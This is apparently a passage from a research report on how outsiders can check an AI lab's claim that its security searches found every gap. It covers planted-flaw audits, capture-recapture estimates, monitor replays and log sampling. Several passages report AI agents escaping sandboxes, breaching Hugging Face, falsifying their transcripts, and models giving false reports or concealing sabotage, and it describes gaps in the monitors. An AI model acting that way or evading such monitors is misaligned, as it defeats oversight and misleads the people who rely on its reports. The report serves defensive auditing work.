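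*AuditBench* shows that the way a behaviour is planted can greatly affect how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the behaviour. Before the training against confession, the models trained on conversations admitted to the behaviour in about 9 per cent of answers, and those trained on documents in about 51 per cent. The models trained on documents also remained much easier to audit after that training. An auditing agent's sensitivity to a behaviour planted in either way may therefore not match its sensitivity to one that arose by accident.

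A lab learns more from failing a test with planted flaws than from passing it. A search that misses half of the flaws is weak, provided they are no subtler than the ones the lab worries about. If the search finds all of them, the lab knows only that it can find flaws of that sort. The same limit applies when somebody plants flaws in a lab's real systems during an audit.

### Programs that failed together

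Pooling runs and adding teams both depend on the searchers missing different things. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a similar assumption, that versions of a program written separately by different programmers fail independently. If they did, a vote among the versions would be very reliable.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

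Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on all the same tests. If those two had failed independently, they would probably not have coincided even once.

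Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Several students had made the same mistake about geometry, and more than one, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Knight and Leveson also suggest that testing may remove the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the ones that people share. If the same is true of security searches, different searchers should miss more of the same flaws in a lab's later searches than in its early ones, because engineers will already have fixed the flaws that only some searchers miss.

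The experiment covered a single problem and fairly short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson didn't know whether the result would hold for other programs. When supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli later added that informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

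### When a lab's models search its own systems

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this again. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were at least different people with different educations, but the agents that search a lab's systems may all run on the same model.

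When two searches each rarely miss a gap, even a small overlap in their misses can greatly raise the chance that both miss it. Suppose each search misses a gap 5 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.25 per cent of the time. If joint misses are ten times as common as chance predicts, as joint failures were among the 27 programs, both will miss it 2.5 per cent of the time. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50 per cent chance that a gap remains, and both searches find nothing. The outsider would then put the chance at about 0.25 per cent if the misses are independent, and about 2.4 per cent if they overlap. The factor of ten comes from one set of students and one problem, so it may not apply to AI agents.

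In Anthropic's experiment, pooled runs succeeded about three times as often as single runs, so different runs of an agent must find different evidence. Repeating a search with the same model is therefore worthwhile.

The audit of the three saboteurs is the closest thing to direct evidence, because Anthropic uses Claude models to help assess new Claude models, but it doesn't show whether a model is especially likely to overlook faults in related models. The agent had recorded the sabotage and failed to report it properly, which any company's model might have done. A more troubling transcript from the experiment shows a Claude model without the sabotage training giving a clearly false report when placed in the role of a monitor, a role in which labs do use models. Bowman found no other clear sabotage by that model, so this may have been an isolated lapse.

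A better test would give the same planted flaws to agents built on different companies' models and count how often they miss the same ones. If two Claude agents missed the same flaws far more often than a Claude agent and another company's agent did, the difference would measure what a lab loses by relying on its own model. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and their agent, so outsiders could run this kind of test without a lab's permission.

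### Auditors who report what the client wants

Someone who looks for flaws may also find one and not report it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They looked at the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

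Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator in 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

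The researchers also had readings repeated at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Such false readings were about 80 per cent less common under the new system.

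Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported differently in each, so better auditors do not explain the change. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at factories in the new system. Bad incentives can stop auditors from looking for problems as well as from reporting them. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, but under the old system they may often not have done so. Factories paid 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably invented figures without taking a sample.

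Under the old system, about 44 per cent of true readings broke the limits and auditors reported about 16 per cent as doing so, which suggests they disclosed roughly one violation in three. Under the new system they disclosed about six in seven. If a security search had a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious gap, and the reviewer reported one in three of the gaps found, an outsider would hear about an existing gap only about 20 per cent of the time. A clean report would then reduce a 50 per cent suspicion that a gap exists to about 44 per cent. If the reviewer reported six in seven, it would reduce the suspicion to about 33 per cent. Reporting every gap found would reduce it only a little further, to 29 per cent, because the search would still miss some gaps.

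Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones reduced their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it often cut off a factory's electricity or threatened to close it when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them.

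Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The repeat visits may have had one too, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after somebody had recently rechecked one of their clients. The parts also seem to depend on each other. An unsupervised auditor could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and an auditor whom the factory could dismiss would still have a reason to please it.

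The trial's lessons apply best to the parts of an AI audit that a second examiner can measure again, such as whether a repair is in place or what share of an agent's traffic the monitors cover. They apply less well to searches for unknown flaws. If a second team finds a serious gap, the first team either missed it or concealed it, with no way to tell which from the finding alone. If the second team finds nothing, both teams may have missed the same gap. In Gujarat, readings clustered just below the limit, which suggested that some were invented even before anyone compared them with the repeat measurements. A report that lists no flaws has no such pattern, so a reader can't tell whether the auditor searched thoroughly, searched badly or concealed flaws.

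The audit markets also differ. Audits in Gujarat were cheap and many firms competed for them, while few organisations can examine an advanced AI lab. Duflo and colleagues write that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that in the United States this has not reliably kept reports accurate without regulation. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes time to understand. A lab's systems certainly take time to understand, so any rule about who chooses and pays AI auditors would have to give them enough time to learn those systems.

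## What software security and regulated industries show

People have searched widely used software for security flaws for decades. Researchers can use the records of those searches to estimate how long natural flaws survive, which they can't learn from experiments with planted flaws. Defence contracting, aviation and the issuing of website certificates have a comparable history of self-assessment and outside checks, and some of the outside checks failed.

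### How long flaws survive expert search

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study of 207 *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker learns of them. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the flaws came from an anonymous group of vulnerability researchers, some of whom had worked for governments. The collection covered 2002 to 2016, and more than half were still unknown to the public.

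Flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before someone fixed them or a software upgrade made them unusable. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that software makers fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often somebody else found a flaw that the group was keeping secret. Others found 5.76 per cent of the flaws in an average year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. A year of searching by everyone else therefore had a sensitivity of about 6 per cent for flaws of this kind. An outsider who initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a program contains such a flaw, and hears of no discovery for a year, should still put the chance at about 49 per cent. The real sensitivity may be somewhat higher, because governments and criminals who find a flaw often don't publish it.

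*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a higher figure of 12.7 per cent. This is the share of flaws that at least two separate parties had reported, out of 2,679 in four open-source programs. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical.

| Flaws | Period | Number | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.76% a year |
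| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

The two studies differ mostly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted flaws they could use, and who presumably valued those that nobody else was likely to find. *Taking Stock* looked at flaws that had been reported to the maker, so it includes many that were easy to find. The studies also measured different events. RAND counted secret flaws that later became public, while *Taking Stock* counted second reports of the same flaw. People rarely send a second report once the maker has released a fix, so *Taking Stock* observed each flaw only between the first report and the fix.

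Poor record-keeping also lowers the count of flaws found more than once. Two groups discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Herr and colleagues point out that RAND did not publish its data and had accurate dates for only about 127 flaws.

In the first version of the paper, they mistakenly counted some cases in which Google's automated testing system had reported the same flaw twice. Removing these and other false duplicates lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. A lab could make the same mistake if it treated reports from two copies of one model as independent discoveries.

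A low rate of rediscovery can mean that a program has so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. Estimates of unseen flaws from overlap rely on this reasoning. But a low rate can also mean that the remaining flaws are few and very hard to find. Herr and colleagues cite a simulation in which the rate was 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for mature software. They also cite data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. In that data, a second person reported 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of those one level below. If the same pattern holds inside AI labs, a second search is least likely to confirm the most serious gaps.

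### Old flaws and new searchers

In 2026 AI models began to find many flaws in code that people had already reviewed heavily. Anthropic reported early in the year that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 100 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches preview of AI vulnerability scanner Codex Security*. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to find hundreds of security issues in 19 open-source projects. The projects had accepted dozens of fixes by the time of the report. Both labs have an interest in advertising such numbers, and a count of issues doesn't show how many were serious.

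A search can also find new attacks that combine well-known flaws. *OpenAI's Codex chained decade-old DoS attacks to crash web servers* describes how OpenAI's coding agent combined two techniques, each public for more than ten years, into an attack that could crash several widely used web servers. A reviewer who had judged each technique harmless enough on its own would have had to reconsider that judgment.

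Anyone could have read the faulty Brotli code for at least three years before OpenAI disclosed the flaw in October. Root.cz's *Kritická zranitelnost Broccoli2Shell umožňuje vzdálené spuštění kódu* lists versions 1.0.3 to 1.2.0 as vulnerable, and version 1.1 dates from August 2023, according to Tux Machines' *Google’s Brotli 1.2 Released After Two Years with Faster Compression* (2025).

At least one expert did read the code. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* (2026) reports that the Google engineer who corrected it in February described his change only as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier" and did not mention security. He evidently understood the mistake well enough to fix it. OpenAI says its own tools found months later that it was also a security hole, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026).

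Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports that Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, announced the flaw on 21 October, and that by 26 October a threat intelligence firm had recorded attempts to exploit it on the internet. The fix had been public for eight months before the announcement.

People might have been able to find these flaws without AI. Perhaps nobody had spent enough time on the right part of the code. Either way, an outsider judging how much to trust a past search can conclude that years of public access and expert attention had left serious flaws in place.

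A claim to have found all detectable gaps can be true when a lab makes it and false later, even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a lab says in January that it has found every gap that an agent built on its best model could find in a week. In April it trains a better model, which finds a new gap in an afternoon. The January claim was correct for the January model, but it doesn't hold for the new one. The same thing can happen when an outsider publishes a flaw in software that the lab uses, because anyone who reads the news can then find a gap that previously only a very good searcher could have found. A lab that makes such a claim should therefore state its date and the model that did the searching.

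### US defence contractors who scored themselves

Some of the best evidence on security self-assessment comes from US military contractors. Those that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet the 110 security requirements in a government standard, NIST SP 800-171. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so its score can fall as low as −203.

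The Department of Defense recognises three levels of assessment and places more confidence in scores from deeper assessments. It assigns low confidence to self-assessment, the basic level. It had reason to, because in 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required protections.

The largest known difference between a company's own score and an outsider's involved MORSE Corp. DTC Today's *Your SPRS score is a first impression* reports that the company gave itself 104 and that an outside assessment put the true score at −142. MORSE had reported losing only 6 of the 313 available points, when the assessment found it had lost 252. It paid $4.6 million to settle the resulting case in 2025. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in a case about inflated scores on 15 contracts.

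These cases arose under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies for deceiving the government to get paid. It lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and a whistleblower at MORSE received $851,000. The law gives companies a reason to assess themselves honestly even when no inspector is coming. The government can also act before a break-in. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November 2026 settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over allegations that included inaccurate assessments, although the government had not pointed to any specific attack or leak. But a whistleblower can report only what someone inside the company knows, so this remedy doesn't address gaps that everyone has missed.

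Court settlements can't show how common inflated scores are, because the government only brings cases where it already suspects something. Surveys give a rough idea. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that average self-assessed scores reached a record high, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their own score fell from 89 to 65 per cent. According to MeriTalk, only 63 per cent of the contractors in the study that had gone through an outside assessment passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had paid advisers to help them prepare. CyberSheath, the company behind the study, sells help with compliance, so it benefits when contractors doubt themselves.

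MORSE only had to report which of 110 listed requirements it met, and its score was still wrong by 246 points. A lab that searches its own systems for unlisted gaps has a much harder task. Outside checks can also fall short, since an assessor who works through a list will catch a false answer but may miss a flaw that isn't on it.

The government had planned to replace many of these self-assessments with inspections. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), set up a scheme to verify that contractors had put the protections in place. The first phase began in November 2025 and required only self-assessment. The second was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required many contractors to hire an accredited outside assessor.

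On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) reports that the department's main concern was that the cost and paperwork were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The head of one five-person company later told Congress that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. In September the department told its contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment.

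Contractors must still meet the same standard while the Pentagon's CMMC Phase 2 requirements are suspended. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) explains that the suspension changed only who checks, and that the department would rely on self-assessments and selected inspections by its own staff. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set out short-term and medium-term steps for the scheme in late October. The suspension was still in force in mid-November.

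Some large contractors still want their suppliers to have outside certification. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which only 23 per cent of the main contractors said they were relaxing this requirement. Redspin, which carried out the survey, sells assessments for the certification.

The scheme had its own weaknesses. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department had no process for checking that the body authorising outside assessors had approved only those who met all the requirements. An unqualified assessor could therefore produce a certificate that looked like any other. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that the scheme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

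### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

Aircraft certification in the United States is halfway between self-assessment and outside inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets large manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to examine and approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

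The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor at a time. False readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

According to the final report of the US House transport committee, published in September 2020, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case for the software assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and that none of them told the agency.

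The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the FAA's representatives who answered, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they depended on the company they were checking for their income. Their position was worse in one respect, because an auditor can find another client more easily than an engineer can find another employer.

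Besides pressure, poor communication was also part of the problem. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that information about the software had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, but some officials who needed to know about the change did not. OpenAI had the same kind of failure in July 2026, when the people who restarted its evaluations had not heard about the agents' message board. Even a completely independent inspector might have missed the danger after receiving the same fragments.

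Delegation also has defenders. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep and improve it. Manufacturers employ most of the people who understand a new aircraft in detail, and commercial flying had become much safer over the decades that the FAA relied on them. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in December 2020, but it gave the FAA more control over which employees represent the agency and made it illegal for managers to pressure them.

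AI labs are in a similar position to Boeing, since their own staff know the training systems best. The 737 MAX case suggests that a lab could use its employees as examiners, provided that they can report problems to an outside body without asking a manager and that someone there receives every report.

### DigiNotar and the audits it passed

Outside audits can fail even when the auditor does what the standard requires. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it. Anyone with a false certificate for Google can impersonate Google's website and read what visitors send. Browser makers and the Dutch government trusted DigiNotar partly because it had passed its audits.

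In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the certificate issuer DigiNotar and created at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept traffic to Google's services, and investigators counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

The accounting firm PwC had audited DigiNotar against a European standard for certificate issuers. Such an audit concentrates on management, such as whether the company has written rules for checking a customer's identity, protecting its signing keys and controlling who may approve a certificate. The auditors did not try to break into the network. The Dutch Safety Board criticised this reliance on procedures in its 2012 report. Fox-IT, which examined DigiNotar's systems after the breach, found outdated software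 on the public servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it inspected, and too little separation between important systems. A test attack would probably have exposed at least some of these weaknesses.

Official supervision also had a gap. The Dutch telecommunications regulator oversaw certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, but the law gave it no oversight of ordinary website certificates, the kind that caused the damage.

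DigiNotar's response to the breach bears even more directly on whether a lab has found everything. The company noticed the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. Its owner, VASCO, later stated that an external security audit had concluded at the time that DigiNotar had cancelled all the false certificates. At least one, for Google, was still valid. It came to light at the end of August, after an internet user in Iran noticed a browser warning and asked about it on a public forum. The auditors had missed it even though they knew about the break-in and their specific task was to find what the intruder had left.

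PwC's audits may well have been accurate by the standard they applied, since DigiNotar could have had the required procedures and still had an insecure network. The harm came from people who took compliance with that standard to mean that an intruder could not get in. The industry later changed its standard, and since 2013 it has required companies that issue website certificates to scan their systems regularly for vulnerabilities and commission a test attack every year.

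### Differences from AI labs

DigiNotar and the 737 MAX are well known because they went wrong. A break-in that an audit prevented doesn't lead to a parliamentary report, and a company that inflates its score without being caught doesn't appear in any settlement. These cases can therefore show how a check fails but not how often. To learn that, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without outside checks, ideally assigning the checks at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with their auditors.

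Failures also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and usually find it, so aviation regulators can reliably learn what to fix, though only after a terrible loss. A contractor that loses military drawings to a foreign government may never know. An AI agent's escape from its sandbox may also go unnoticed if it harms no one, at least until the agent does something that people outside the lab can see. Regulators of AI labs may therefore have to rely more on inspection than the FAA does, because they will learn less from accidents.

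The older industries all had a slowly changing standard to check against. The Pentagon still scores contractors on the second revision of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST published a third in 2024. An old standard has drawbacks, as the DigiNotar case showed, but two assessors using it should give the same company roughly the same score. That is how MORSE's score of 104 could be shown to be wrong. AI labs rebuild their training environments within weeks, and examiners have no comparably accepted standard for them, though new laws on AI audits may eventually produce one. Until then, two competent examiners could check different things in the same sandbox and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

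## Ways an outsider can test the claim

Examiners have no accepted standard for AI training environments, so the lab and the outsider must first agree on what counts as a thorough search. The outsider can use several methods, which need very different amounts of access. Only two of them, planting flaws and commissioning a second search, let the outsider estimate how many gaps the lab missed. The others mostly check whether the lab's account of its work is accurate and whether its repairs hold.

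### Auditing the search itself

Medical researchers register a trial before they enrol patients, which makes it harder to change what the trial measures after seeing the results. A lab can do the same for a security search by giving an outsider, before it starts, a list of the systems it will examine, a description of the attackers it will imitate, and its rule for when to stop. During the search, it logs the target, effort and result of every attempt. It keeps all its findings, including those it dismisses, and records its reasons for dismissing them.

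The outsider compares the log with records that the searchers did not write. Bills for computing time show whether the agents ran for as long as the lab says. Network records may list machines that are missing from the lab's inventory. Anthropic's first review of its transcripts was incomplete because the agents that compiled the list of transcripts left some out.

Dismissed findings need a second opinion from someone with different training, since even CAISI's experts at first judged two serious flaws useless to attackers. The outsider only needs to review a random sample. If the lab dismissed 300 findings and the outsider judges three out of a sample of 30 to be serious, then about 30 of the 300 are probably serious.

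Searchers can satisfy a strict-sounding stopping rule by luck. For example, they might stop after 300 attempts in a row without finding a new flaw. By the rule of three, such a streak suggests that at most about 1 per cent of attempts would reveal one. But the searchers restart the count after each discovery, so they get many chances at a lucky streak. If 1 per cent of attempts really do reveal a new flaw, each streak has a 5 per cent chance of reaching 300, and the chance that at least one of 20 streaks does so is about 63 per cent. An outsider can avoid this problem by asking for 300 fresh attempts after the searchers think they have finished.

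A lab that passes this audit has done what it said it would do but may have done it badly, just as DigiNotar could follow the required procedures and still have an insecure network. The lab may also have searched in private first and registered only a search it expected to go well. The outsider can ask about earlier searches but can't easily prove that one took place.

### Planting flaws

An outsider can measure a search's sensitivity by planting flaws that the searchers don't know about and counting how many they find. One or two employees who take no part in the search can help make the flaws realistic. The flaws have to be planted in a copy of the system, because a flaw in the live one would be a real gap that an agent could use. The outsider also has to hide the copy's change history, or the searchers could find the planted flaws by looking at recent changes. This method requires permission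 to alter the lab's software, which most outside reviewers have not had.

Imagine that an outsider plants 20 flaws, and the searchers find 16 of them along with 40 real ones. They found 80 per cent of the planted flaws. If they also found 80 per cent of the real ones, the total number of real flaws is

40 / 0.8 = 50,

so about ten remain. The planted flaws play the same part here as the marked fish in capture-recapture.

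But 20 planted flaws is a small sample. Finding 16 of them is reasonably compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent (the 95 per cent interval). Dividing the 40 real flaws found by each end of that range gives a total of between 42 and 71, so anywhere from 2 to 31 could remain. If the searchers had found 80 of 100 planted flaws, the estimated total would narrow to between about 46 and 56. Even finding all 20 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate as low as 83 per cent, which would leave about eight real flaws unfound.

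The average can also hide a weakness at finding one kind of flaw. Perhaps ten of the 20 planted flaws were wrong network settings and ten were programming mistakes, and the searchers found all ten wrong settings but only six of the programming mistakes. The overall rate is still 80 per cent. But if the 40 real flaws they found consist of ten wrong settings and 30 programming mistakes, a better estimate of the total is 10 / 1.0 + 30 / 0.6 = 60. That leaves an estimated 20 flaws unfound, all of them programming mistakes, rather than the ten that the simple calculation suggests.

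Planted flaws are especially useful when a search finds nothing real, because they give an estimate of the detection rate, which would otherwise have to be guessed to apply Bayes' rule. If the searchers found 16 of 20 planted flaws and no real ones, someone who had put the chance of a remaining gap at 50 per cent should lower it to about 17 per cent. Given the interval for the detection rate, the result could be between about 5 and 30 per cent.

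All these estimates assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, and the auditing experiments give reason to doubt it. If the searchers find natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, the total in the first example is 100 instead of 50. The outsider can reduce this error by putting back real flaws that engineers have already repaired, though some searchers may remember them.

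### A second, separate search

The outsider can commission another team to search the same frozen copy and use capture-recapture to estimate how many gaps both teams missed. The teams should not talk to each other, and they should hand in their lists at the same time. The second team should differ from the first as much as possible, for example by using another company's model. That may be hard to arrange, since a lab has good reasons not to show its source code to a competitor's model.

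Somebody also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw, and the estimate depends heavily on this. If the teams find 40 and 30 flaws and the outsider counts 20 matches, the estimated total is 60. With 24 matches, it is 50. Counting more matches lowers the estimate, which benefits the lab, so the outsider should do the matching, preferably by a rule written before the lists arrive.

Planting flaws before both teams start also helps test whether they search independently. If one team misses 4 of 20 planted flaws and the other misses 6, independent teams would have about one missed flaw in common. The second team would miss all four flaws that the first team missed only about three times in 1,000 by chance. If that happens, the teams probably share blind spots, and the capture-recapture estimate is too low.

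### Retesting repairs

After the lab repairs its flaws, the outsider repeats each original attack to catch repairs that do not work at all. But a repair can block one particular attack and leave the underlying mistake in place, so the outsider also varies the attack and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the software. Security engineers call this *variant analysis*.

OpenAI could have used a search for variants in July 2026. According to its technical report, agents reached the internet that month through a second flaw in an internal service that the company had just secured. Nobody can know whether the search would have found the second flaw in time, but it would at least have focused on the right software.

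Retesting takes little effort with a collection of old attacks. When testing its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI used a set of attacks that the UK's AISI had discovered both to measure its monitoring and to improve it. A good score on attacks that engineers have practised on is weak evidence that the system will stop new ones, so an outsider should withhold some attacks from the lab.

The repairs also have to reach every machine that needs them. The outsider can check this by sampling. If 59 machines chosen at random all have the repair, the outsider can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of the machines lack it. In a network of 10,000 machines, as many as 500 could still lack it.

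Retesting covers only flaws somebody has already found. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had escaped sandboxes before and that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

### Replaying an old incident

OpenAI retested its monitors on a larger scale in October 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current monitoring system and how the company evaluates it, including tests on recorded incidents. OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face through the new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours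 before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in.

The replay shows that OpenAI has probably closed a known gap in its monitoring, which is worth checking. It reveals little about unknown gaps, because the company's engineers had studied this incident for months and improved the monitors in response. The replay also covers only one incident, and a monitor that catches one in five incidents of this kind would have a 20 per cent chance of passing.

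The agents in a recording also can't react. In a live run, an agent that lost one route might look for another, but a replay can't show what it would have tried or what the staff would have done with the alert. When an agent escaped in September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the monitors flagged it.

The September escape is better evidence for the monitors than the replay, because nobody at OpenAI knew beforehand what the model would do, but it is a single case. An outsider could make replays more like the escape by using incidents that the monitors' designers have never seen, such as those recorded by other labs and government institutes. The outsider should mix these with plenty of ordinary activity, because a monitor that raises an alert about everything would otherwise pass.

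### Sampling the activity records

An outsider can draw a sample from the lab's records of what its agents did, read it, and compare any incidents with the ones the lab has disclosed. This could reveal incidents that the lab knew about but didn't report, as well as incidents that nobody there had noticed.

This works only if nobody has altered the records. OpenAI's guidance of September 2026 recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express. A lab can also give each new entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its code changes too, and the later entries no longer match. A lab that sends the latest code to the outsider every day can't change earlier entries unnoticed.

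Neither technique guarantees that the records were complete or accurate when they were written. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. The outsider therefore needs a second source, such as network logs that the agents cannot access, and should check that every run in the billing records has a transcript.

Serious incidents are rare, so a random sample must be large to be likely to include one. If 50 of a million transcripts contain an unreported incident, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of including one of them. The outsider would need to sample about 60,000 for a 95 per cent chance. It is more efficient to sample heavily from runs that look suspicious, such as those with alerts that staff dismissed, and to take a smaller random sample from the rest.

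OpenAI already does some sampling of its own. The first layer of its monitoring uses *activation probes*, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends the next layer a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear. If the next layer finds three incidents in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60, because each incident in the sample represents about 20 in all the cleared activity.

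The highest-risk activity doesn't go through this check. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the second layer, where another AI model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. This review is more thorough, but the 5 per cent sample can't show how much the reviewing model misses. An outsider would learn most by having people or a different company's model read a random sample of what the second layer has cleared.

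### Offering public rewards

Companies have long paid strangers who report security flaws, and OpenAI more than quadrupled its top rewards in November 2026. A public reward requires less cooperation from the lab than the other methods, and it can attract people no auditor would have thought to hire. If someone collects the reward, that disproves the statement that no such flaw exists, but it is much harder to interpret a reward that nobody collects.

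Most people will search for flaws only if they expect it to be worth their time. If a search takes $10,000 worth of work and has a one in 50 chance of success, the reward has to be at least $500,000 to cover the cost. A reward of $100,000 would attract only people who put their chances at one in ten or better. As a system becomes more secure, those chances fall, so fewer people try, and the reward may stay unclaimed because nobody is looking. People who find a flaw may also keep it secret or sell it to someone else, as the secret collection studied by RAND suggests.

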